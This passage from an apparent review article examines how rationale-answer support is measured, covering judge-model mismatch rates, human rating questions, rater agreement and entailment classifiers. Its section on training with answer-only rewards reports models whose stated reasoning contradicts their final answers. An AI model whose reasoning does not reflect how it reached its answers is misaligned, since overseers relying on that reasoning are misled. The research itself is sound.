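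Ovalle and colleagues conclude that mismatches are at least twice as common in languages with non-Latin scripts, but their figures better support a narrower claim. Ukrainian, written in Cyrillic, had rates close to those of Spanish, and when the answers were correct, only Korean clearly stood out. Translation quality could explain part of the difference, because the researchers checked it by hand only for Spanish.

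Despite the low English rates, some of the other 97–99% of rationales may also have been insufficient, because the instructions told the judge to infer the most likely option even if the support was weak or rested on assumptions. The judge also made mistakes. In one published example, the chain rejects option A and argues for option D, which was the model's answer, yet the judge inferred A. The judge and the annotators chose the same option for only 15 of the 24 chains on which the annotators agreed with each other, so the true rates could be well above or below the published ones.

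Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, tested newer models on questions from AI safety evaluations, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. On open-ended moral questions, the judge found a mismatch between reasoning and answer in about 1% of responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 10% from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from, the rates were 26% for Gemini, 15% for DeepSeek and 7% for gpt-oss-120b. In one case, Gemini's reasoning ended by favouring "testing / evaluation", but its answer was "pretraining".

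The 26% is hard to interpret because Gemini provides only a summary of its reasoning, and the problem the judge reported most often was that the reasoning was too thin to have produced the answer. The full reasoning may have been adequate. The judge also marked one DeepSeek response as inconsistent because it contained no reasoning. But the judge missed some real mismatches. Its recall was 0.71 when Santano tested it on 60 labelled transcripts, most of them altered to contain a mismatch.

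### Training on answers alone

Small models that answer questions about images have much higher mismatch rates. Researchers often train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer in the right format, whether or not the reasoning leads to that answer. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) and *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) both describe models whose answers contradict their reasoning after such training.

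*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model with seven billion parameters over 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on spatial questions rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning did not lead to the answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one example, the model argues that the answer is "lamp" and then correctly answers "box". When the researchers also required the reasoning to match the answer and the image, mismatches fell to 1.7% and accuracy reached 67.2%, so the higher accuracy did not depend on the mismatches.

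The judge in that study ignored the image, so the mismatch rate does not count reasoning that misdescribes the image if the answer agrees with that reasoning. In the model trained only for correct answers, more than a quarter of the reasoning's claims about the images were wrong.

*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found mismatch rates between reasoning and answer from 8% to 100% across four models and five sets of image questions. The 100% came from the smallest model on a set of visual puzzles, where it still answered 51% correctly. The measure counts reasoning that reaches no conclusion as a mismatch, and small models often write empty or unfinished reasoning. When the reasoning did not match the answer, the answer was right more often than the conclusion the reasoning implied. The models evidently reached these answers in some way that their rationales did not include.

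A rationale can also agree with its answer and still contain bad reasoning. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a blind human audit of 100 problems that four small models had all answered correctly. Depending on the training method, the auditors classed 18% to 37% of the reasoning chains as spurious, meaning they contained errors the model never fixed.

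### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Changing only the rules of a test can greatly change the rate. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) translated each step of a chain of thought into formal logic and used a solver to check that it followed from what came before. If a step did not follow, a language model looked for a missing premise in the source text or in common knowledge. With these added premises, 45.2% of chains passed on logic puzzles, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law, although the model answered 76–81% of the questions correctly. Without them, the pass rates were 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. These low rates are unsurprising because the check then starts with no established facts, so even a step that repeats the question has no premise to support it.

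Support rates depend as much on the questions as on the rules for measuring support. With the same student and the same entailment model, Eisenstein and colleagues measured a support rate of 64% on one dataset and 81% on the other. The model that Kancheti and colleagues trained for correct answers had an average mismatch rate of 26.1%, but its rate was 57.1% on the hardest of their seven datasets. A system with an 81% support rate on easy questions may therefore be worse than one with a 64% rate on hard questions.

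Measures with similar names can differ completely. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a "draft-answer consistency" of 19.5% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B on a set of hard science questions. The researchers replaced the conclusion of each draft with a different one, and the 19.5% is how often the model adopted the replacement. A model that always ignored the replacement and gave the answer its earlier steps supported would score zero, so the figure doesn't mean that four-fifths of QwQ-32B's answers contradict its reasoning.

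## What do human raters judge when they say a rationale supports an answer?

Human support ratings depend heavily on the question researchers ask raters. A rater should accept the rationale about Fran and Scrooge's nephew for the answer "Fred" if asked whether it is relevant, but reject it if asked whether it is sufficient. Some published ratings of "support" come from asking about relevance.

### Relevance and completeness

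In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) asked raters both questions. In their system, a large language model writes a rationale for each option of a multiple-choice question, and a smaller model uses the rationales to choose an answer. Raters judged 100 of the generated rationales for questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and compared them with human-written rationales. They used a three-point scale, and the scores run from 0 to 1.

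| Quality | Question to raters | Generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | How factual is the rationale? | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Grammaticality | Is it grammatical? | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| New information | Does it add anything that the question and answer do not state? | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Supports answer | Is it relevant to justifying the answer? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Completeness | Does it provide enough information to justify the answer? | 0.65 | 0.82 |

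The score of 0.87 for "supports answer" measures relevance, so it does not show that the rationales were sufficient. Completeness is much closer to sufficiency, and the generated rationales scored only 0.65 on it. They trailed human-written ones by 0.03 on relevance, which could easily be chance with 100 questions, but by 0.17 on completeness, which is probably too large a gap to be chance.

A rationale can be relevant to an answer without supporting it. Asked where to put leftover cake, the system wrote "Oven is used to bake cakes" as its rationale for the option "oven". The sentence is true and concerns both cakes and ovens, so a lenient rater might call it relevant, but it gives no reason to put leftovers in an oven.

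Even the completeness score is not the percentage of rationales rated complete. If a middle rating counts as half a point, a score of 0.65 could mean that 65% of the rationales were rated complete and 35% got no points, or that 30% were rated complete and 70% partly complete.

Wang and colleagues adapted their questions from *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021), in which crowd workers rated explanations written by people and by GPT-3, an early large language model. In the original version, raters first said whether the explanation added new information. If it did, they said whether that information was relevant to justifying the answer, and if it was, whether there was too little, enough or too much of it. Wiegreffe and colleagues added the first step because some explanations only restated the question with the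 answer filled in. "Fran's son is Fred" would fail this step, so raters would not go on to judge its support.

Wang and colleagues asked raters about the relevance of the whole explanation and describe no such filter. Their generated rationales scored higher on support than on new information. If raters answered every question for every rationale, they must have rated some rationales higher for supporting the answer than for adding new information. Answer leakage could therefore raise this kind of support score.

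### Graded answers and overall verdicts

Other studies use a single question. In *e-ViL*, a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) asked raters, "does the explanation justify the answer?" Raters could answer yes, weak yes, weak no or no, scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The cut-off for support can change which explanations look better. For human-written explanations about film scenes, 51.3% of the ratings were "yes" and 36.6% were "weak yes". For another dataset, of explanations about whether a picture supports a sentence, the figures were 55.1% and 27.7%. The second dataset scores higher if only "yes" counts as support, but the first scores higher if "weak yes" counts too, by 87.9% to 82.8%. The weighted scores are almost equal, at about 0.77 and 0.76.

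Raters who answer only a single question must also decide for themselves how much justification is enough. Kayser and colleagues therefore asked raters to select an explanation's main shortcomings, such as insufficient justification of the answer. Their example is "because it's cloudy" as a reason for "the sea is not calm". A rater could reasonably give that a "weak yes" and select this shortcoming to explain why.

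The broadest question raters answer is whether an explanation is acceptable. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that acceptability had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with support, compared with 0.31 with grammaticality and 0.05 with new information. For CommonsenseQA, raters found human-written explanations from the ECQA dataset more supportive than GPT-3's but less acceptable. The human explanations were less grammatical, and many also argued against wrong options that the raters could not see.

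*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) used two more yes/no questions. Raters first saw an explanation and a label marking an answer option as right or wrong, and judged whether the explanation alone made the label reasonable. They then saw the question as well and judged whether the explanation gave a valid reasoning path to the label. All three studies collected ratings of human-written explanations from ECQA, and the results vary widely.

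| Question to raters | Study | Result for ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation relevant to justifying the answer? | Wang and colleagues | 0.90 |
| Is its new information relevant to justifying the answer? | Wiegreffe and colleagues | about 85% yes |
| Does it provide enough information to justify the answer? | Wang and colleagues | 0.82 |
| Does the explanation alone make the label reasonable? | Kunz and colleagues | 68% yes |
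| Is the explanation acceptable? | Wiegreffe and colleagues | about 55% yes |
| Does it provide a valid reasoning path? | Kunz and colleagues | 49% yes |

Wording explains only part of the difference between the studies. They also used different raters and samples, and Kunz and colleagues included explanations, which are often poor, of why wrong options are wrong. But within each study, the results differ by 8 to 30 points even though the explanations stayed the same.

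### What raters see and know

Raters usually see the answer along with the rationale, and their opinion of the answer can affect the rating. In pilot studies, Wiegreffe and colleagues found it hard to avoid bias against an explanation when they disagreed with the answer it defended. So they gave raters only correct answers, hid the other options and told raters to treat the answer as correct even if they disagreed. This removes one bias, but a rater who already has the answer in mind may not notice that the rationale never mentions it. Hiding the other options also makes it harder to notice that a rationale supports two options equally well.

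Another approach is to make raters solve the task first. Kayser and colleagues had raters answer the question and discarded their ratings if they got it wrong. Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, likewise made sure that raters could solve the task before they judged the explanations. This screens out people who misunderstand the question or don't read it. But the remaining raters already know the answer and probably a reason for it, which they may read into the rationale. The screening also excludes people who could not have answered alone, who need the rationale most.

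Both studies also collected ratings only for answers that the model got right. This avoids good arguments for wrong answers, but it makes the ratings hard to compare with a support rate, which normally covers wrong answers too. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that the restriction may overestimate the quality of explanations. They had GPT-3 explain the correct answer to every question, including those it got wrong when it answered by itself. On CommonsenseQA, raters judged the new information relevant about 85% of the time for questions GPT-3 could answer and 65% for the others. On a set of entailment problems, the figures were about 40% and 55%, so the restriction does not always raise a model's ratings.

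Showing raters the source helps them catch false statements. In an example from Kayser and colleagues, "There is a person riding a surfboard on a wave" would be a good reason for the answer "surfing", but the picture shows a dog on the surfboard. But the source also lets raters work out the answer without the rationale, as they could in the timing experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. A rating of sufficiency is easier to interpret if raters see the rationale before the source. Kunz and colleagues did something similar by having raters judge each explanation before seeing the question.

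Similarly, knowing the subject helps raters spot false claims but also helps them fill gaps without noticing them. Raters also need some skill at rating. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave crowd workers a qualifying exam, and the first 17 candidates matched the researchers' answers on 5 to 14 of the 18 questions. The pass mark was 11, so a qualified rater could have disagreed with the researchers on seven questions.

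### How far raters agree

Two raters who both say yes most of the time will often agree by chance. Agreement statistics correct for this. The usual one is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters each say yes to 80% of rationales, they would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 79% of the time, kappa is (0.79 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.34. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that can also be calculated when some ratings are missing.

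Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.34, which they call fair. This figure covers the whole evaluation, so agreement on "supports answer" could be higher or lower. Pooling can hide serious disagreement on one question, because raters will seem consistent overall if they agree that nearly all the rationales are grammatical and that many add little. When Wiegreffe and colleagues collected ratings of ECQA explanations, alpha was 0.20 for all the questions together but 0.03 for support. Across their seven sets of explanations, alpha ranged from −0.12 to 0.68 for support and from 0.04 to 0.25 for the amount of information, the question closest to sufficiency.

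Alpha can be low because raters often disagree or because their ratings vary too little for agreement to exceed chance by much. About 85% of the support ratings for ECQA were "yes", so raters probably agreed on roughly three-quarters of the explanations, but chance alone would produce about that much agreement. In the ratings of valid reasoning by Kunz and colleagues, raters disagreed more often. They said yes to 49% of the human-written ECQA explanations, and alpha was 0.18, which corresponds to agreement on about 59% of them when guessing would give 50%. These raters were three of the researchers, who knew the dataset well, so inexperience is an unlikely cause. They evidently had different ideas of what a valid reasoning path is, or found many of the explanations borderline.

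Such labels are a poor standard for testing an entailment model. Suppose every rationale has a right answer and each rater errs independently and equally often in both directions. Agreement of 59% then implies that each rater is right about 71% of the time, and the majority of three about 80% of the time. A perfect entailment model would therefore be marked wrong on about a fifth of the rationales. Using the majority label as the standard would also distort the estimates of the model's error rates, which are needed to correct a support rate. Adding raters would reduce independent errors, but not errors that most raters share, such as taking "support" to mean relevance.

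Raters can agree closely on whether an explanation justifies an answer. Majumder and colleagues asked two people this question about each explanation, with the same four possible replies as Kayser and colleagues, and kappa was between 0.72 and 0.81 on their five datasets. Their raters solved the task and saw only correct answers. They also judged systems of very different quality, and large differences in quality make agreement easier.

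But raters who agree with each other may still disagree with another group, so high agreement evidently does not make one group's ratings a standard for everyone. Majumder et al. and Wiegreffe et al. both collected ratings of human-written explanations from CoS-E, an older dataset for CommonsenseQA. Many of these explanations are barely grammatical, such as "webmath is designed to help you solve" as the reason why a sum about apples is a maths problem. In the first study, 74.5% of the ratings were an outright "yes" to whether the explanation justified the answer. In the second, raters called the new information relevant only about 35% of the time and found about 5% of the explanations acceptable. Agreement was good in both studies, with a kappa of 0.79 in the first and an alpha of 0.68 for support in the second. The questions, samples and instructions differed, so neither group is necessarily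 wrong.

### Do higher-rated explanations help a model more?

Kunz and colleagues tested whether the explanations people rate highly are also the most useful to a model answering the question. They trained one version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to generate only explanations and another to predict the label as well. A separate classifier then used each question, answer option and explanation to predict whether the option was right. Human raters judged 200 random examples from ECQA and 200 from e-SNLI, a dataset of entailment problems with explanations.

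| Explanations for ECQA | Supports label | Valid reasoning | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8% |
| From the model that only explained | 51.3% | 28.5% | 46.0% |
| From the model that also predicted | 32.0% | 10.7% | 46.8% |
| Human-written | 68.2% | 49.0% | 94.5% |

Raters clearly preferred the first model's explanations, but the two sets were equally useful to the classifier. On e-SNLI, raters judged 67% and 69% of the generated explanations to be valid, yet the classifier did slightly worse with them (about 86.5%) than without explanations (89.8%).

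Kunz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that false or irrelevant statements can contain useful hints. One question asks how an archaeologist felt when he saw artifacts he knew were fake, and the option being tested is "painful memories". The first model wrote the sensible but uninformative "Painful memories is not a feeling." The second wrote that a person afraid of being embarrassed "is called a bad person", which is nonsense but might direct the classifier towards a different option.

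The paper's title is too strong for these results. Human-written explanations had the highest ratings and were by far the most useful, so ratings and utility were at least partly related. But much of that utility may have come from leakage, since some human-written explanations say only that an option is not appropriate. The classifier's accuracy is also a weak test of whether the raters were right about support, since an explanation can help a model without justifying anything. Later sections describe before-and-after tests that try to control for this.

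An experiment with larger models found a similar gap. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained four small language models on reasoning about which events in a person's life overlapped in time. They used four types of reasoning text: raw chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those chains, explanations based on them, and short rule-generated traces known to be correct. Three of the four models became most accurate when trained on the raw chains. But the 100 human participants, 25 for each type of text, rated the raw chains lowest on every measure of clarity and the rule-generated traces highest on nearly all of them. A companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), found that training models on deliberately incorrect traces paired with correct answers did not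 consistently lower accuracy.

One rating is directly relevant to sufficiency. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps. The raw chains scored 3.33 and the summaries 4.54. A summary of under 100 words is unlikely to have fewer gaps than the text it summarises, unless the model that wrote it added steps. The participants were probably reacting to how easily they could follow the text, so long, rambling reasoning seemed incomplete to them.

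### Preferences between rationales

Many evaluations have people choose the better of two responses instead of answering separate questions, which measures only relative quality. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-3's explanations to those in CoS-E by 78.9% to 7.2%, with the rest ties. But raters found only about 5% of the CoS-E explanations acceptable, so being preferred to them is weak evidence of quality.

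Li and colleagues tried to find out which of their twelve qualities, defined earlier, explain people's preferences. They took 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses, and 80 questions from a smaller benchmark. Language models scored the responses on each quality, and the three lead researchers scored a sample by hand. The team then trained a model to predict the preferred response from the scores and estimated how much each quality contributed.

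Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of overall preference. Plausibility and correctness are poor signs of support, because plausibility here means whether a rationale sounds right "regardless of truth", and correctness includes the answer as well as the steps. People may prefer a response because its answer is right, even if the reasoning does little to establish it. Overall preference can also hide specific weaknesses. On the smaller benchmark, GPT-3.5 scored better than the generally stronger GPT-4 on arithmetic and on avoiding contradictions.

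Li and colleagues recommend scoring the qualities separately, which makes sense, but their ranking of the qualities is tentative because it varied with the judge. On the smaller benchmark, informativeness made a response more likely to win according to one language model's scores and less likely according to another's. They also report no agreement statistics for the three human annotators, so it is unclear whether people can score completeness more consistently than they can pick a preferred response.

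## How closely do entailment models match human judgement?

The best models now agree with people about which answer a rationale favours as often as people agree with each other. In *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, a language model and human annotators read the same responses. Kappa for which answer the reasoning favoured was 0.92, both between the model and people and between pairs of people. Agreement on whether the reasoning contained a flaw was lower, with a kappa of 0.70 for both comparisons. The small classifiers used to calculate many support rates can do much worse.

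### Equal rates can hide disagreement

A model and a group of people can accept the same share of rationales without accepting the same ones. Suppose people accept 60 of 100 rationales, and each of three models also accepts 60 (the figures are invented).

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and people both accept | 57 | 45 | 36 |
| Only people accept | 3 | 15 | 24 |
| Only the model accepts | 3 | 15 | 24 |
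| Both reject | 37 | 25 | 16 |
| Model's support rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Same judgement as people | 94% | 70% | 52% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0 |

Model C agrees with people no better than if it accepted 60% of the rationales at random. All three models match the human acceptance rate because the rationales that only the model accepts balance out those that only people accept. This may not happen with other rationales. Model B accepts 75% of the rationales that people accept and 37.5% of those they reject. At these rates, if people accepted 90 out of 100 rationales from a better system, Model B would accept only about 71.

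An entailment model that makes many errors can still rank systems correctly if its error rates are similar across systems, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular rationale.

*Attributed Question Answering* (2022) compared an entailment model with human raters on systems that answer a question and cite a Wikipedia passage as evidence. For 1,000 questions, five trained raters judged whether the passage supported the answer, and the majority decided. Across systems, the raters' and the model's support rates had a correlation of 0.96. For the best system, the raters' rate was 65.5% and the model's was 66.3%. But the correlation on individual questions was much lower and varied between systems, so the researchers advise against relying on the model's scores for individual questions.

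The model's rates matched human rates better for some systems than for others. For a system built with very little training data, people accepted 48.6% of the passages and the model accepted 41.9%. The gap between this system and the best one was 17 points by human judgement and 24 points by the model's. If the model had made errors at the same rates on both systems, its gap would have been smaller than the human one, so it was probably stricter with the weaker system. The match was also worse for systems that used the entailment model to choose their passages. People rated those passages lower than the overall trend predicted, presumably because choosing the highest-scoring passages favours those the model mistakenly scored too high.

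A newer language model, GPT-4o, showed a similar contrast between agreement on individual labels and agreement on system rankings. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared it with NIST-trained human assessors. Both judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an answer. They chose the same label for only 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, but ranked the 45 competing systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79.

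### Which verdict does the rationale express?

The closest match between models and people comes from a task with only two possible answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, studied models that decide whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home" and explain why. Three of the researchers judged whether the decision could be derived from the rationale for a tenth of the training rationales, and they were unanimous on 99.7% of these. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 99.6% against the majority judgement, and DeBERTa, a small entailment classifier, had 97.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

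The task was probably easy, because the models already had the decision when they wrote rationales to explain it. Several published examples state the decision outright, as in "The image fails to be persuasive because". A classifier could score very well by doing little more than recognising such statements.

The classifier that Mikhailov and colleagues used had a harder task, since the judge models they studied could prefer either of two responses or declare a tie. Members of the research team read 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the instruction or the responses, and chose the verdict each rationale expressed. Their choices matched the classifier's on 72% (kappa 0.58). Two annotators read 135 of the rationales independently and agreed on 92%. The annotators also recovered the writer's verdict from 99% of 75 human-written rationales, so they evidently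 understood the task.

Part of the gap comes from the design of the comparison. Annotators could answer "can't tell", which they did for 30 rationales, but the classifier always gives a verdict, so all 30 count as disagreements. Agreement on the other 360 was 78%. In 40 of the remaining 79 mismatches, the classifier predicted a tie where annotators preferred one response. In another 30, it predicted the opposite preference.

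The classifier was more reliable when it was more confident. It agreed with people on 84% of rationales when its highest entailment probability was at least 0.5, but on 61% when the probability was lower. Only 44% of all the judges' rationales in six languages reached 0.5. An ordinary support rate with that threshold therefore could not have exceeded 44%, whereas the annotators recovered the judge's own verdict from about 86% of the rationales in their sample.

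Agreement also depended on which judge had written the rationale, from 54% for Qwen3-32B to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true range is probably narrower, because these are the extremes of twelve judges and each judge had only 24 to 39 rationales. The variation still casts doubt on comparisons between judges. The classifier labelled 87% of Gemini's rationales as implying their verdicts, compared with 73% of Qwen's, but some or all of that difference may come from how accurate the classifier is on each model's writing.

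The classifier recovered the judge's verdict from 79% of the rationales for correct verdicts but only 70% of those for wrong ones, which would suggest that judges justify their mistakes less clearly. The annotators found no such drop, recovering the verdict from 85% and 87% respectively. The classifier classified 14% of the rationales for wrong verdicts as expressing the correct verdict, compared with 2% for the annotators. On wrong verdicts, the gap between the annotators and the classifier was largest in English (92% against 68%) and smallest in Urdu (83% against 77%), so unfamiliarity with the language is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

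In the masking test described earlier, Mikhailov and colleagues removed every sentence containing a word such as "better" or "tie". This only slightly lowered the share of wrong verdicts that the classifier recovered, but the classifier failed in one example where Gemini had preferred response B's account of what makes a survey tool unique. The masked rationale still said that response A confused general benefits with unique selling points, and that this made A's list less precise.

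Most readers would guess that the judge preferred B. The classifier gave all three verdicts a probability of almost zero and selected A because its score was the highest. The choice of A is not defensible, but the low scores are, because a criticism of A does not strictly entail that B is better. No annotators read the masked rationales, so it is unclear how often people would have recovered the verdict.

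### Are the reasons good enough?

A rationale can state a verdict without justifying it. Models and people can agree closely about the quality of reasoning, at least on average. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) examines how compressing a model's working memory affects its reasoning. In that study, Claude and a human annotator judged whether the reasoning in 400 outputs was correct, and they agreed on 94.6% (kappa 0.89). Two people agreed on 96% of a subset of 50 outputs.

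Most of the disagreements concerned a missing step, an unsupported shortcut or an incomplete justification for a correct answer. These are failures of sufficiency, so the overall figure probably overstates how well the two agree on sufficiency. In another disagreement, Claude accepted reasoning with a false step that put 18.13 on the wrong side of 18.5 but did not change the final answer.

Lee and colleagues got much lower agreement when they asked whether the image supported the claims in the rationale. GPT-5's kappa with the human majority was 0.15. Kappa rose to 0.42 when they used more detailed guidelines, five worked examples and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. They then tested the new version on 300 more rationales.

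| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra accepts | 238 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra rejects | 33 | 20 |

Lee and colleagues call this version conservative and suggest using it to screen rationales, since people accepted 96% of those it accepted. That is only about six points better than a random selection would do, because people accepted 90% of all the rationales. The model also accepted 9 of the 29 rationales that people rejected.

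### People and GPT-4 on ten datasets

Sanyal and colleagues scored people and GPT-4 against existing dataset labels, not against each other. They took 100 premise–hypothesis pairs from each of ten datasets and had three crowd workers judge each pair. On the measure described earlier, which weights "support" and "not support" equally, people averaged 0.73 and GPT-4 0.75.

The averages are similar, but there are large differences on individual datasets. GPT-4 scored 0.13 higher than people on questions about everyday stories and 0.12 higher on an entailment dataset designed to be difficult. People scored 0.13 higher on questions about social situations and 0.11 higher on statements about school science. The researchers sorted the 400 pairs from these four datasets by the kind of inference they required.

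| Kind of inference | Share of pairs | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| One simple step, such as a substitution or negation | about 25% | People, slightly |
| Several steps | about 20% | GPT-4, clearly |
| The premise lacks some general knowledge | about 30% | Similar overall |
| The premise lacks a detail specific to the situation | about 25% | Similar overall |

In one pair that needs several steps, the question is whether *Joe* was a book before it was a film. The reader has to find in a long list of credits that the 2013 film is an adaptation of a 1991 novel. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that people do worse on such pairs because they can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once, but did not test this.

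When general knowledge was missing, people were better at supplying common sense and GPT-4 was better at supplying facts about named people and things. For example, a language model may fill in the name of Scrooge's nephew more readily than most people would. When the missing detail was specific to the situation, both people and GPT-4 tended to invent it, although neither could have known it.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the labels. In one item, Alex tells campers a very scary ghost story. The label for "Skylar will want to run screaming next" is "support", and the label for "Skylar will want to cry next" is "not support", because the first was the right answer in the original quiz. The story doesn't strictly establish either one. Newer models may also have closed the gap on simple inferences.

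The strangest result is a score of 0.48 for both people and GPT-4 on ECQA, the dataset of human-written explanations discussed in the previous section. It looks like a failure, but it comes from the way the measure works:

score = (F1 for "support" + F1 for "not support") / 2

The F1 for a label combines the share of items given that label that deserve it with the share of items deserving it that receive it. Sanyal and colleagues used only the explanations for correct answers, so every ECQA item has the label "support". A model that accepts every item therefore scores 1, while a single rejection reduces the F1 for the other label to zero and halves the score, which is the average of the two F1s.

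A score of 0.48 therefore means an F1 of 0.96 for "support". If r is the share of explanations accepted, that F1 equals 2r / (1 + r), so r is about 0.92. People and GPT-4 each accepted about 92% of the explanations. A classifier trained on entailment datasets scored 0.37, so it accepted only about 59%.

People and GPT-4 can support the same share of explanations while disagreeing about which ones. If each rejected 8 of the 100 explanations, they could have agreed on anywhere from 84 to all 100. The human figure is also generous, because the researchers counted workers' "partially support" answers as support.

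### Errors in both directions

The ECQA result fits a common pattern in which trained classifiers miss support that people see. *ExpertQA* (2023) tested one on claims and the evidence cited for them. When the classifier accepted a claim, people usually did too, but it rejected many claims that people accepted. According to the researchers, this happened because the classifier needed evidence for every part of a claim, while people filled gaps with their knowledge of the world. As with the rationale about Fran, whether these rejections are mistakes depends on the definition of support.

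Models also accept what people reject. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "no support" for 18% of the pairs, while people chose it for 35%. GPT-5 accepted a rationale that mentioned "security personnel" when the image showed only people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) reports a model that accepted deliberately corrupted rationales that a human rater rejected. Strictness varies among both language models and classifiers. GPT-6 Astra was stricter than people about images, and the classifier that Chen, Choi and Durrett tested accepted about a fifth of the answers to unanswerable questions.

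The leniency looks more serious if partial support counts as support. GPT-4o's support rate was then 82%, compared with a human rate of 65%. If only full support counts, the rates were 46% and 41%.

Human assessors are sometimes wrong when they disagree with a model. To study the disagreements, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the pairs again. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original assessors (kappa 0.07). One answer claimed that Taylor Swift became less naive as she matured. The cited passage includes the words "now she's way less naive", yet the assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". For another sentence, the assessor chose "full support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". Part of that sentence was about Joe Jonas, whom the published excerpt of the passage does not mention.

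Still, 0.27 is low agreement, so the study is weak evidence that GPT-4o can replace human judges and better evidence that one person's label is a poor standard for testing a model.

Showing people the model's label first makes the comparison harder to interpret. On a separate group of topics, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and exact agreement was 72% instead of 56%. The label may have helped them avoid careless mistakes, or they may have just followed it.

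### Filtering out unsupported rationales

An entailment model that often disagrees with people can still improve a system's answers. Sanyal and colleagues tested this with self-consistency, a method in which a language model writes many chains of thought for the same question and the most common answer is chosen. They generated 40 chains per question, used an entailment model they had trained for the purpose to score how well each chain supported its answer, and chose the most common answer among the five highest-scoring chains.

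The paper illustrates the idea with a question about which body system breaks down food into cellular energy. Three of the five chains shown answer "respiratory" and two answer "digestive". One of the "respiratory" chains describes food being broken down in the mouth and absorbed into the circulatory system, and another attributes the process to the cells. Neither supports "respiratory", and discarding both would change the winning answer to "digestive".

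Filtering raised the accuracy of all four language models, averaged over one set of commonsense questions and two sets of science questions.

| Model that wrote the chains | Vote of all 40 chains | Vote of the best five |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Codex | 59.6% | 68.7% |
| LaMDA | 67.2% | 74.1% |
| ChatGPT | 87.3% | 89.0% |

The weaker models gained most, perhaps because they wrote more chains that did not support their answers. Keeping five chains worked best on average. With fewer, one bad chain could change the result of the vote, and with more, the filter let in too many poor ones.

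These gains do not show that the entailment model's scores match human judgements of support. The model was trained to score a correct answer above the wrong ones for the same text, so it may have given higher scores to chains with correct answers whatever their reasoning. The training data also included ECQA, whose questions come from the commonsense dataset that the researchers used to test the filter. That overlap cannot explain the gains on the science questions, but the model could have identified many of those correct answers without the rationales too. Scoring the answers without their rationales would have shown how much of the improvement came from assessing the reasoning.

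## Why do the two measures disagree when the answer can be guessed from the question?

A rater who already knows the answer can fill in what the rationale leaves out, often without noticing, and accept an insufficient rationale. A strict entailment model rejects it because the model uses only what the rationale contains. If this is common, human support ratings should exceed the entailment-based support rate by more on guessable questions than on others.

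In the Fran example, the rationale establishes only that Fran is the mother of Scrooge's nephew, but the answer is "Fred". A rater's judgement will probably depend on how much of *A Christmas Carol* they remember.

| What the rater knows | Likely verdict | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the story | Does not support | The rationale contains no name |
| Scrooge's nephew is called Fred | Supports | The rationale combined with a remembered fact |
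| Fran's son is called Fred | Supports | Possibly the remembered answer alone |

The data contain the same "yes" from raters who learned something from the rationale and raters who didn't. A rater who knows only the nephew's name learns from the rationale that he is Fran's son, but one who already remembers Fran's son learns nothing and might have accepted a much worse rationale.

Suppose the system had answered "Peter", one of Bob Cratchit's sons, with the same rationale. The rationale doesn't name anyone, so it supports "Fred" no better than "Peter", and a strict entailment model should reject both. Raters who know the story would accept "Fred" and reject "Peter", so their verdicts depend partly on whether the answer is true, and not only on the rationale.

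### How large could the gap be?

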